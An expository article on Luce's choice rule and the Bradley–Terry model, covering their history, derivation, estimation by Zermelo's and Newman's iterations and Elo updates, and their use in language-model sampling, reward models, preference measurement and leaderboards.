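# Luce's choice rule and the Bradley–Terry model as models of pairwise choice in language models

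## Where probabilistic models of choice came from, and the terms needed

A person who compares the same two things twice may choose differently the second time. A taster may prefer one sample on Monday and the other on Thursday, just as a chess player may beat an opponent in one round and lose to them in the next. A theory that assigns a fixed winner to each pair cannot fit these results, so a theory of choice has to predict how often each option wins over many repetitions. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) observe that empirical and experimental studies almost always treat an individual's choices as probabilistic.

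Luce's choice rule and the Bradley–Terry model are two closely related ways of predicting these frequencies. Both attach a positive number, a strength, to each option, and both make the probability of choosing an option proportional to its strength. The set of options from which someone chooses is the menu. On a menu that holds only A and B, with strengths v(A) and v(B),

P(A wins) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

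So an option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction. An option's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, and the first option's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Luce's rule covers menus of any size, including the menus of two that the Bradley–Terry model covers.

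### From handwriting to individual choice, 1927 to 1959

In 1927 Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can read. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gives examples ranging from gray values and lifted weights to handwriting specimens and children's drawings. An observer can usually say which of two specimens is better, but has no unit for saying by how much. Thurstone derived a unit from the observer's inconsistency. Because people judge the same pair differently on successive occasions, he concluded that the inner response to a specimen fluctuates, and that the observer chooses whichever specimen produces the higher response at that moment. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often the judgment reverses, so the proportion of times one is chosen over the other can measure the distance between them.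 This calculation requires an assumption about how the responses are distributed, and Thurstone assumed a normal distribution. The method also requires the observer to judge each pair many times, without answering "equal".

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to paired comparisons through chess at about the same time. In the usual tournament, each player meets every other player the same number of times, and the organisers rank players by games won, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo granted in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, which appeared in English in 2001, that this method had worked well in practice for ranking players. But he wrote that it "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", because some players have then played more games than others. For example, a player who had won six out of ten games against the weakest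 entrants would rank above one who had won five out of eight against the strongest, though few chess players would call the first result better.

To fix this, Zermelo gave each player an unknown strength, used the formula above for the probability of winning, and looked for the strengths that make the actual results of the tournament most probable. A win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one. The statistician Mark Glickman remarks in his *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo asserted the formula without justifying it, although Thurstone was using a different curve in the same years. Zermelo tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924, which the former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, also an accomplished mathematician, wrote to him in 1929 to express his appreciation and noted that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem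 before.

Zermelo's paper had little influence for decades. (Glickman dates it to 1928; others give 1929, the year of the journal volume.) The earliest citation Glickman could find in the paired-comparison literature is a passing mention from 1955. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit two Canadian professors, John Moon and Leo Moser, with bringing the paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. By then, American chess players already had a rating system, developed by Arpad Elo, that was based on the same model. Elo did not cite Zermelo and may never have heard of the paper.

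Ralph A. Bradley and Milton E. Terry published the formula again in 1952, and it now carries their names. They were working on taste tests of food. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, describes tasting panels that marked samples on arbitrary numerical scales. Some panel members used the whole range and others only a small part of it, and everyone's palate tired. He quotes two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because they had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples shrink when a third, better sample was added. A taster who only has to say which of two samples is better needs no scale and little memory, but the experimenter then has to combine many separate judgments of pairs into a statement about all the items.

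Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls the Bradley–Terry model a heuristic extension of the case of two items. With two items, the probabilities of choosing each add up to one and can be read as measures of worth. Bradley and Terry supposed that each item in a larger set also has one such number, and that the two numbers belonging to any pair determine the odds within that pair. Ten items form 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own win rate, but the model has only nine free numbers (ten strengths, of which only the ratios matter), so it cannot represent every combination of win rates. Bradley therefore held that statisticians should check the model against the data where they can. In his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests, it usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

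Thurstone had explained choice frequencies by an unobservable process inside the observer. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematician who worked mainly on psychology, instead set a condition on the frequencies themselves, his choice axiom. The axiom connects menus of different sizes by requiring, roughly, that removing some options leave the relative chances of the remaining ones unchanged. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, draws the same contrast, describing the axiom as an intuitively plausible constraint on observable choice probabilities and Thurstone's theory as postulating an imaginary process underneath them.

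According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Luce's motive for the axiom was that people often choose in stages. A diner may first settle on fish and then decide between cod and trout. Luce accepted that the result of a complex decision probably depends on how the chooser divides up the menu along the way, but he argued that the result of a simple two-stage decision should not. If the axiom holds for every menu, one can prove that the chooser's frequencies are exactly those that some fixed set of strengths would give.

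Bradley and Terry postulated the strengths in a statistical model, while Luce derived them from a condition on behaviour. On menus of two, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, so some authors speak of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. But a taster could fit the Bradley–Terry model on every pair and still break Luce's axiom when choosing among three samples, so data on pairs cannot establish the axiom, however plentiful they are. Yellott shows that several different theories of Thurstone's type match the axiom exactly as long as the chooser sees only pairs, and that only one of them still does when menus of three are included.

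### The terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. For a given prompt the network computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and this number is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

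P(token i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator of the model can usually set. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the first token down to 51%, and lowering it to 0.5 takes it up to 87%. Higher temperatures make the choice more random, and as the temperature approaches zero the token with the largest logit wins nearly always.

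This is the strength formula for a very long menu, with the exponentiated logit in place of the strength. At temperature 1, the logit is a score in the sense used above. Statisticians used the word "logit" first, to mean the log-odds of an event. The two uses are related because, at temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds of one token against the other. A single logit is not a log-odds, though, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

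To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the softmax probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions.

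Developers first train the network to predict the next token in very large collections of text. Many then train it further on human comparisons, in which a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use many such marks to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply to a prompt a single number. They then adjust the policy so that replies with high numbers become more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the rater's choice as a Bradley–Terry comparison with the reward model's number as the score. A reward model computes this number from the text of the prompt and the reply, so it can rate replies that no rater has seen, whereas Zermelo had a separate number for each chess player and could not rate someone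 who had not played.

### Four uses, and who does the choosing

The formula has four uses in work on language models. It appears in sampling, which is the random draw of the next token, and in reward models. Researchers also use it to measure a model's preferences by asking the model to choose between two options, for many pairs, and fitting strengths to the answers. Leaderboard operators use it to rank language models by people's votes between two models' replies to the same prompt.

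The uses of the formula differ in who chooses and in whether the formula is guaranteed to hold. In sampling, the language model chooses among tokens, and the formula holds by construction because softmax computes it. When researchers measure preferences, the model chooses between things described in the prompt, such as two outcomes or two products. Each pair makes a different prompt, for which the network computes fresh logits. Softmax does not guarantee that the answers to all these prompts fit one set of strengths, so here the formula is a hypothesis that has to be tested. For a reward model, the chooser is a human rater, or in practice usually a pool of raters. On a leaderboard, a crowd chooses between language models. Fang and colleagues also note that the objects being compared change between reward models and leaderboards. A model's strength on a leaderboard therefore measures what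 voters liked, not what the model itself would choose.

Moving from one chooser to many requires an extra assumption, as Thurstone recognized in 1927. He defined his scale so that a single observer's responses were normally distributed, but he had to assume a normal distribution for a group in which each member judges each pair only once. He thought the assumption safe for judgments of handwriting as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

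Bradley and Terry's first paper contains a small example of such a split. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The table, with figures from Bradley, shows the number of wins for each diet and, in brackets, the fitted strengths, scaled to add up to one.

| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.05) | 7 (0.53) | 8 (0.25) |
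| 2 | 7 (0.47) | 5 (0.30) | 12 (0.43) |
| 3 | 7 (0.47) | 3 (0.17) | 10 (0.33) |

The first judge liked diets 2 and 3 equally and hardly ever chose diet 1, which was the second judge's favourite. The pooled figures put diet 2 first and diet 1 last, an order that neither judge's own figures give. The pooled figures also make the three diets look fairly similar, although most of the variation in the data comes from disagreement between the two judges.

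## Luce's choice axiom and the rule that follows from it

P(x, T) is the probability that a person picks option x from menu T, and P(S, T) is the probability that the pick from T is in the subset S. Luce stated his axiom in a 1959 book, and *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) restates it in modern notation. The axiom has a multiplication part and a deletion part.

The multiplication part covers menus on which the chooser discriminates imperfectly. This means that for any two options in T, the chooser picks each of them at least some of the time when those two are the whole menu. On such a menu, for every set R that lies within S, where S itself lies within T,

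P(R, T) = P(R, S) × P(S, T).

Let T be a restaurant's full menu, S the fish dishes and R the cod. If a diner picks fish from the full menu on half of all visits, and picks cod three times in five when only fish is available, the diner should pick cod from the full menu on three visits in ten. The equation concerns only the frequencies, so the diner does not have to settle on fish first.

The deletion part covers the other menus. If T holds an option x that the chooser never picks over some other member of T when only those two are available, then striking x off the menu changes nothing:

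P(R, T) = P(R without x, T without x).

Horan notes that Luce himself described this part in 2008 as "often ignored". Most restatements make it unnecessary by assuming that no probability is zero. An earlier version, from 1957, consists of the multiplication equation alone, with no condition on the menu. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) use the 1957 version in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* and point out that it coincides with the 1959 axiom as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

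### From the axiom to strengths

Assume for now that every option does have some chance on every menu. Take any menu T that includes x and y, let S be the pair {x, y}, and apply the multiplication equation once to each option:

P(x, T) = P(x, {x, y}) × P({x, y}, T)

P(y, T) = P(y, {x, y}) × P({x, y}, T)

Dividing one line by the other removes the common factor:

P(x, T) / P(y, T) = P(x, {x, y}) / P(y, {x, y}).

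The right-hand side does not depend on what else is in T, so the odds between x and y are the same on every menu that includes both. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA also implies the multiplication equation. If the odds never change, moving from T to a smaller menu S multiplies the share of every remaining option by the same factor. The shares on S must add up to one, so that factor is 1/P(S, T).

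To build the strengths, choose any option r as a reference and set v(r) = 1. For every other option x, let v(x) be the odds of x over r when the menu is just {x, r}. On a larger menu M that includes r, constant odds give P(x, M) = v(x) × P(r, M). Since the probabilities on M add up to one, P(r, M) must be 1 divided by the sum of the strengths on M, and therefore

P(x, M) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. This is Luce's choice rule. If M does not include r, add it. On the enlarged menu the odds between x and y are v(x)/v(y), and taking r away again leaves them alone, so the formula holds on M as well.

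The strengths are unique up to a common factor. If a second set of strengths, w, produces the same choice probabilities, then w(x)/w(r) equals the odds of x over r, which is v(x), so w(x) = w(r) × v(x) for every option x. The second set is the first multiplied by the constant w(r), so only the ratios of strengths matter.

On menus of two, the rule implies the product rule. The odds of A over C are v(A)/v(C), which is v(A)/v(B) times v(B)/v(C), so they equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, give the equivalent form that Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965:

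P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

Each side of the equation is the probability that three independent pairwise choices form a cycle in one direction, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The two directions must be equally likely. Luce and Suppes showed that when no win rate is zero, some set of strengths fits the win rates for all pairs if and only if this equation holds for every three options.

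The product rule implies strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, both odds are at least 1, so their product, which is the odds that A beats C, is at least as large as either of them. A therefore beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity does not imply the product rule, since Thurstone's model with normal fluctuations satisfies the first but not the second.

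### An example with strengths of 6, 3 and 1

Let A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1. Luce's rule gives these shares, in per cent:

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A and B | 66.7 | 33.3 | – |
| B and C | – | 75 | 25 |
| A and C | 85.7 | – | 14.3 |

The odds of A over B are 2 on both menus that include them. When C is removed from the full menu, its 10 percentage points are split between A and B in a ratio of two to one. The odds of B over C are 3, so the odds of A over C are 2 × 3 = 6, as the product rule requires. The multiplication equation also holds, since A's 60% share of the full menu equals its 66.7% share against B alone times the 90% share that A and B have together on the full menu. If a fourth option with a strength of 10 is added, it gets half of all choices, and the other three shares halve to 30%, 15% and 5%.

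Thurstone's normal model gives almost the same answer on these pairs. If A beats B 66.7% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, it predicts that A beats C about 86.5% of the time, less than one percentage point from Luce's figure. According to Yellott, Luce's 1959 book includes a table showing that the two models' predictions for pairs are virtually identical.

### What data on pairs can show

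Suppose another chooser has exactly the pair rates in the table but picks A, B and C 50, 40 and 10% of the time when all three are available. Its pair rates fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but only with strengths in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which predict 60, 30 and 10% on the full menu. Adding C lowers the odds of A over B from 2 to 1.25, which violates the axiom. A language model whose pairwise answers fit the Bradley–Terry model could violate it in the same way.

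Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call the axiom vacuous for pairs. On the menu {x, y}, the only sets that contain x are {x} and the menu itself, and with either one as S the multiplication equation just sets P(x, {x, y}) equal to itself. But data on several pairs together can refute the axiom, even if no larger menu is ever offered. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Each of the three odds is 2, so their product is 8. On the menu of all three, the corresponding odds multiply to 1, whatever the shares of A, B and C are. At least one pair must therefore have different odds on that menu than it has alone, which the axiom rules out.

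The axiom is also only one way to extend pairwise choices to larger menus. Ragain and Ugander (2016), in *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains*, model a choice from a larger menu as a random walk among its options. In a simple version of their model, the walk moves from x to y at a rate equal to y's win rate against x, and an option's share is the long-run fraction of time the walk spends there. If the pair rates fit strengths, the shares match Luce's rule exactly. The model also yields a share of one third for each option for the circular chooser above, for whom no strengths exist.

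Few experiments cover all menus or even all pairs. For an arbitrary collection of menus, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that strengths exist if and only if a general version of the product rule holds. This version applies to any chain of options that returns to its start and in which each option shares a menu with the next. The odds along the chain, each taken from a menu that contains both neighbours, must multiply to 1. In an experiment with the menus {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, no menu lies inside another and no three pairs form a circle, so neither Luce's axiom nor the ordinary product rule can be tested. Yet if a does better against d than b does, while b does better than a in {a, b, c}, no strengths can fit the choices.

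Some experimental designs cannot test Luce's rule. In a star design, the experimenter compares every option only with one fixed reference. No chain of comparisons returns to its start except by retracing its steps, so every possible set of positive win rates fits the rule perfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that star designs are common in experimental economics and psychology. Adding a single pair that does not involve the reference creates a test, though it may be a weak one. In the example above, 100 choices from the full menu would typically include between 7 and 13 choices of C, so the estimated odds of A over C could easily fall anywhere between 4.5 and 9, although the true value is 6.

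### Options that never win

Luce's rule gives every option a positive strength, so every option has some chance of being chosen. In real data, many options are never chosen. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* gives consumer purchases and international trade flows as examples. It also recounts two of Luce's own cases, in which people may never choose a gamble that offers a smaller chance of the same prize than the alternative, or a bundle that contains less of every good.

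An option can have a nonzero probability of winning and still never win in a sample. One that wins one time in a hundred, on average, has about a 60% chance of not winning in 50 trials. If the probability really is zero, the odds are not a positive number and the derivation above does not apply.

Theorists have dealt with this by adding a stage. In an extended Luce rule, the chooser first discards some options from the menu, always the same ones for a given menu, and then applies Luce's rule to those that remain:

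P(x, M) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summing over the survivors only, if x survives, and 0 if it does not.

The two versions of the axiom put different limits on which options the chooser may discard. For example, someone who prefers sweeter lemonade might always pick a glass with 9 grams of sugar over one with 5, but often confuse 9 with 7 and 7 with 5. The 1959 axiom allows this. When all three glasses are offered, the deletion part of the axiom removes the 5-gram glass, and the taster chooses between the other two as if only they had been offered.

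The 1957 equation does not allow this. If S contains the 9-gram and 5-gram glasses, the equation gives the 5-gram glass no chance on the full menu. Since the 5-gram glass sometimes beats the 7-gram one, the equation can hold with those two as S only if neither ever wins on the full menu. But with the 9-gram and 7-gram glasses as S, the 7-gram glass must sometimes win on the full menu, which is a contradiction. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a chooser satisfies the 1957 equation exactly when the survivors are the options tied for first place in an ordinary ranking and strengths settle the tie. In an ordinary ranking, two options that tie with a third also tie with each other, but the 5-gram and 9-gram glasses each tie with the 7-gram one and not with each other.

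For the 1959 axiom, Horan's threshold rule gives each option a range of values instead of a single point. The chooser discards an option if its whole range lies below the range of another option on the menu. Horan proves that choices follow such a rule exactly when they satisfy the 1959 axiom and one further condition from Luce's book. Under that condition, if x beats y at least half the time, y beats z at least half the time, and at least one of those two wins is certain, then x always beats z. Without any such condition, the axiom is not quite enough in general even for an extended rule. Horan shows that a product rule for circles of four options is also needed, because when one option in each opposite pair always beats the other, no menu of three connects the four odds.

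Luce and Suppes reported in 1965 that critics found Luce's treatment of zero probabilities "distinctly artificial". Horan disagrees because conditions from Luce's 1959 book turn out to describe a natural procedure. But the procedure can make choice probabilities change abruptly. For example, if a chooser discards any option that is more than ten times weaker than a rival, the weaker of two options drops from a 9% share to zero once the ratio passes ten.

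Zeros can also leave the ratio between two strengths undetermined. Suppose that A and B each sometimes beat the other, as do C and D, but A and B always beat C and D. The data fix the ratio of A to B and the ratio of C to D, but any ratio of A to C fits equally well. In the lemonade example, the 9-gram glass always beats the 5-gram one, but the 7-gram glass sometimes wins and sometimes loses against each. The ratio of the 9-gram glass to the 5-gram one is therefore the odds of 9 over 7 multiplied by the odds of 7 over 5.

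A choice probability can also approach zero gradually. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from an ordinary Luce rule in which the strength of option a is exp(u(a)/λ + α(a)), where u is the option's value, α a bias towards it and λ the amount of noise. As λ shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing an option without the highest u approaches zero, and α alone determines the split among the options that have it. Suppose A and B have u = 1 and C has u = 0, and the bias makes A twice as strong as B, with no bias between B and C. At λ = 1, the shares of A, B and C are about 59, 30 and 11%. At λ = 0.25, they are about 66, 33 and 0.6%. In the limit, C is never chosen and A is still chosen twice as often as B.

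### Luce's condition and Arrow's

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on voting rules, in a theorem about combining many people's rankings into one. According to Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, the condition requires the social preference between A and B to depend only on the individual preferences between A and B. Arrow's condition applies when voters change their minds about a third candidate but the set of candidates stays the same, whereas Luce's applies when options are added or removed for the same chooser.

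A procedure can satisfy Arrow's condition, in a probabilistic sense, and still violate Luce's. Suppose a committee draws one ballot at random and elects the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still running. Of 100 voters, 40 put A first, 30 put B first, and 30 put C first with B second. With all three running, A wins with probability 40% and B with probability 30%. If C withdraws, B's probability rises to 60% and A's stays at 40%, so the odds of A against B change from 4:3 to 2:3, which violates Luce's condition. But the probability that the drawn ballot places A above B depends only on how many voters prefer A to B. It stays the same if voters move C up or down their rankings, and in this sense the procedure satisfies Arrow's condition.

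Some confusion comes from another condition, which Arrow studied in papers of 1948 and 1959. It concerns a single chooser whose choices are not random. If the option chosen from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, the person should choose it there too. Luce meant this kind of consistency when he called his own axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" in 1977 and described it as a probabilistic form of Arrow's principle. Paramesh Ray, who compared several conditions of this name in 1973, thought Luce's belonged in an entirely different category because it dealt with probabilities. The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues links Luce's axiom to Arrow's condition for a single chooser, because the options that survive their discarding stage satisfy that condition, but it does not link the axiom to the condition on voting.

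### Reasons to accept the axiom, and its price

This theorem supports the axiom as a norm less than Luce's phrase suggests. If every option on a menu has some chance of being chosen, the theorem's ranking places them all equal. For the chooser with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the rational part of the choice is indifference among the three options, and the strengths only break the tie. The theorem therefore gives no reason to interpret the strengths as amounts of value. Horan instead reads Luce's model as a theory of error, in which the chooser sometimes picks an inferior option by mistake, but picks weaker options less often. On that reading, strengths do measure value, but choosing C one time in ten is a mistake, and the axiom only makes such mistakes consistent from menu to menu.

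Yellott offers a different kind of argument, based on a guest choosing one drink from a tray. The chance that the guest takes coffee should presumably be the same whether the tray holds one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, or several identical servings of each in equal numbers. Luce's rule gives this result if identical servings have identical strengths, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. By itself this invariance is much weaker than the axiom. But Yellott proved that for theories of Thurstone's type, in which each option's value fluctuates independently and in the same way, the invariance holds only if the axiom does. The invariance does not cover duplicating the coffee alone, and Gérard Debreu's counterexample to the axiom relies on near-duplicates of a single option. Ragain and Ugander find the invariance less convincing for sport, because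 a competitor who wins mainly through occasional very good days would gain more than a steady one if each could enter several times.

Luce's rule is useful in practice because it has few parameters. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and fully describing someone's choices from them takes 4,097 probabilities. Luce's rule predicts all of them from the same nine ratios that the Bradley–Terry model needs for the pairs alone. The rule also makes "stronger" mean the same thing in every context. As Gul and colleagues explain, if s is at least as strong as t, then s added to any set of other options is at least as likely to be chosen as t would be if it were added instead.

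Under Luce's rule, the other options on a menu affect an option's share only through their total strength. Adding an option therefore reduces every existing share by the same proportion, even if the new option closely resembles one of the others or makes one look better by comparison. Human choices often do not follow this pattern. Gul and colleagues refer to systematic violations in the empirical literature, and Ragain and Ugander count Luce himself among those who accepted that the axiom does not hold in real choice data. When fitted to people's choices of transport for commuting and shopping trips in San Francisco, Ragain and Ugander's random-walk model predicted choices significantly better than Luce's rule in both datasets.

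Research on the brain suggests one reason for the violations. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) use a model called normalization, in which the brain scales down its response to each option according to the value of everything on the menu. If the random noise in the response stays the same size, a valuable third option shrinks the difference between the responses to the first two and makes the choice between them more erratic. They cite a 2013 experiment by Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher that confirmed several of the model's predictions.

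## The Bradley–Terry model and how its strengths are estimated

Suppose that three options, A, B and C, meet in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 70 times. In terms of the scores s = ln v, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one option beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

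Because score differences are log-odds, the model is a case of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. Each comparison is one row of data, with one predictor per option. When A is compared with B, the predictor for A is +1, the predictor for B is −1 and every other predictor is 0. The outcome is "yes" if A wins. The fitted weights are the scores, so ordinary statistical software can fit the model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, adds that a constant term in the regression measures home advantage if the home team always gets the +1. The same term can measure any advantage an option gets from being listed first.

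The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 1.5, so by the product rule the odds of A over C should be 2.25, a win rate of 69.2%. The observed rate of 70% is very close, but 100 comparisons per pair make this a weak test. At the usual 5% significance level, it would not have rejected the product rule for any number of wins for A over C from about 54 to 82.

### Observed and expected wins

The usual way to estimate the scores is still Zermelo's approach of finding those that make the observed results most probable, now known as maximum likelihood. Let W(i) be the total number of wins for option i and n(i, j) the number of comparisons between i and j. If the results are independent of each other, the logarithm of their probability is

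ℓ = Σ W(i) s(i) − Σ n(i, j) ln(exp s(i) + exp s(j)),

where the first sum runs over options and the second over pairs. The slope of this log-likelihood with respect to one score is

∂ℓ/∂s(i) = W(i) − Σ n(i, j) P(i beats j).

The sum in this line runs over the opponents of i and equals i's expected number of wins, given the scores. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it has no lower local maxima where a search could get stuck.

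In the example, A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70. Scores of 0.417, 0 and −0.417 match these totals, and the corresponding strengths are 1.517, 1 and 0.659. With these strengths, A beats B 60.3% of the time and C 69.7% of the time, which gives A its 130 wins.

Apart from the schedule, the results enter the log-likelihood only through the win totals. Very different results can therefore produce identical scores:

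| Wins out of 100 | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| A second set of results | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| A circular set of results | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Fitted values for all three | 60.3 | 60.3 | 69.7 |

In the circular set, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C usually beats A, so no ranking describes the results. The fitted scores still put A first and C last, as in the example. The scores alone therefore don't show that the model fits. A researcher also has to compare the fitted and observed win rates for each pair.

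### Anchors and infinite scores

Only differences between scores matter, so anyone fitting the model has to choose a zero point by convention. Hunter makes the strengths add up to one. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, makes them multiply to one, so that an average player has strength 1 and any player's strength is their odds of beating an average one. Others set one option's score to zero.

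The convention affects the standard errors but not the predictions. Hunter fitted an extension of the model to the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, and set the score of a driver who had raced only once to zero. Drivers who had competed in all 36 races still had standard errors of about 1.05, because each standard error measures the uncertainty about the gap to the reference driver, whose ability was almost unknown. Fang and colleagues report a recommendation to make the scores sum to zero instead, because this minimises their variance.

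A single anchor is enough only if a chain of comparisons links all the options. If the options fall into two groups and no option in one is ever compared with an option in the other, the data contain no information about how the groups compare.

Even when the options are linked, finite estimates may not exist. In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford showed that they exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group has won every comparison with the rest, doubling the strengths of all its members always makes the results more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. A single undefeated option is enough to cause this. When Ford's condition holds, the estimates are unique up to the choice of anchor.

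Real data often violate the condition. Four of the 87 NASCAR drivers came last in every race they entered, and Hunter removed them before fitting. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance for a similar reason.

Adding prior information makes it unnecessary to discard any players. In Newman's version, each player gets two fictitious games against an average player, one won and one lost. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that a player's probability of beating the average player is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A player that won all ten of its games against average opponents then has estimated odds of 11 to 1 of beating an average player, instead of infinite odds. The fictitious games pull every estimate towards the average, and they have the most effect on players with few real games.

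### Zermelo's algorithm, step by step

With three or more options, no general formula gives the strengths directly. But the condition that expected wins equal observed wins can take the form

v(i) = W(i) / Σ [n(i, j) / (v(i) + v(j))].

The strengths appear on both sides. Zermelo's method is to guess them, calculate the right-hand side, use the results as the next guess, and repeat. If all strengths in the example start at 1, the first round gives

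A: 130 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.3

B: 100 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1

C: 70 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 0.7

In the second round, A's new value is 130 / (100/2.3 + 100/2) = 1.391, and the same calculation gives 0.978 for B and 0.643 for C. Only the ratios between values matter, so the table shows each round's values divided by B's.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1 | 0.700 |
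| 2 | 1.423 | 1 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 1.478 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 1.502 | 1 | 0.658 |
| 6 | 1.515 | 1 | 0.659 |
| Limit | 1.517 | 1 | 0.659 |

Zermelo and Ford each proved that the procedure reaches the maximum from any starting point if Ford's condition holds. Hunter's explanation of why also applies to many extensions of the model. The terms −ln(v(i) + v(j)) make the log-likelihood difficult to maximise because they tie the strengths together. Replacing each of these terms with its tangent line at the current guess gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at that guess and lies below it everywhere else. This function is easy to maximise one strength at a time, and its maximum is Zermelo's next guess. Since the log-likelihood is at least as high as the simpler function at the new guess, each round improves the fit until the procedure reaches the maximum.

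The procedure can be slow. Newman rearranged the same condition into a different update:

v(i) = Σ [w(i, j) v(j) / (v(i) + v(j))] / Σ [w(j, i) / (v(i) + v(j))],

where w(i, j) is the number of times i beat j. On artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's update took about 1,270 rounds on average to reach a given accuracy and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data. For plays in a season of American football, for example, the figures were 49 and 15.

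This speed depends on updating the strengths one at a time, so that each calculation uses the latest values of the others. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that updating them all at once can prevent Newman's method from converging. For example, suppose there are only two options, and A beats B 60 times in 100. Newman's formula sets v(A) to 1.5 times the old v(B), and v(B) to the old v(A) divided by 1.5. If both start at 1 and are updated together, the ratio of A's strength to B's alternates between 2.25 and 1 forever. If A is updated first and B then uses A's new value, the ratio reaches the correct value of 1.5 after one round.

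Adding fictitious games can slow the fitting. On dominance data from 15 captive wolves, Zermelo's update took about 2,400 rounds without them and about 49,000 with them. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) proves that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets weaker. Two fictitious games are a weak prior here because each wolf had nearly 1,400 recorded interactions.

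### Elo ratings as single steps

Chess federations update ratings as results come in, without refitting the whole history. The Elo system does this with a rule that follows from the slope above. When i beats j, the slope of the log-probability of that one result is 1 − P(i beats j) with respect to s(i), and the same number with a minus sign with respect to s(j). Elo's rule moves each score a small step in the direction of its slope:

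s(i) increases by k × (1 − P(i beats j)), and s(j) decreases by the same amount.

Fang and colleagues describe the Elo update as one step of stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, the same kind of step used to train neural networks.

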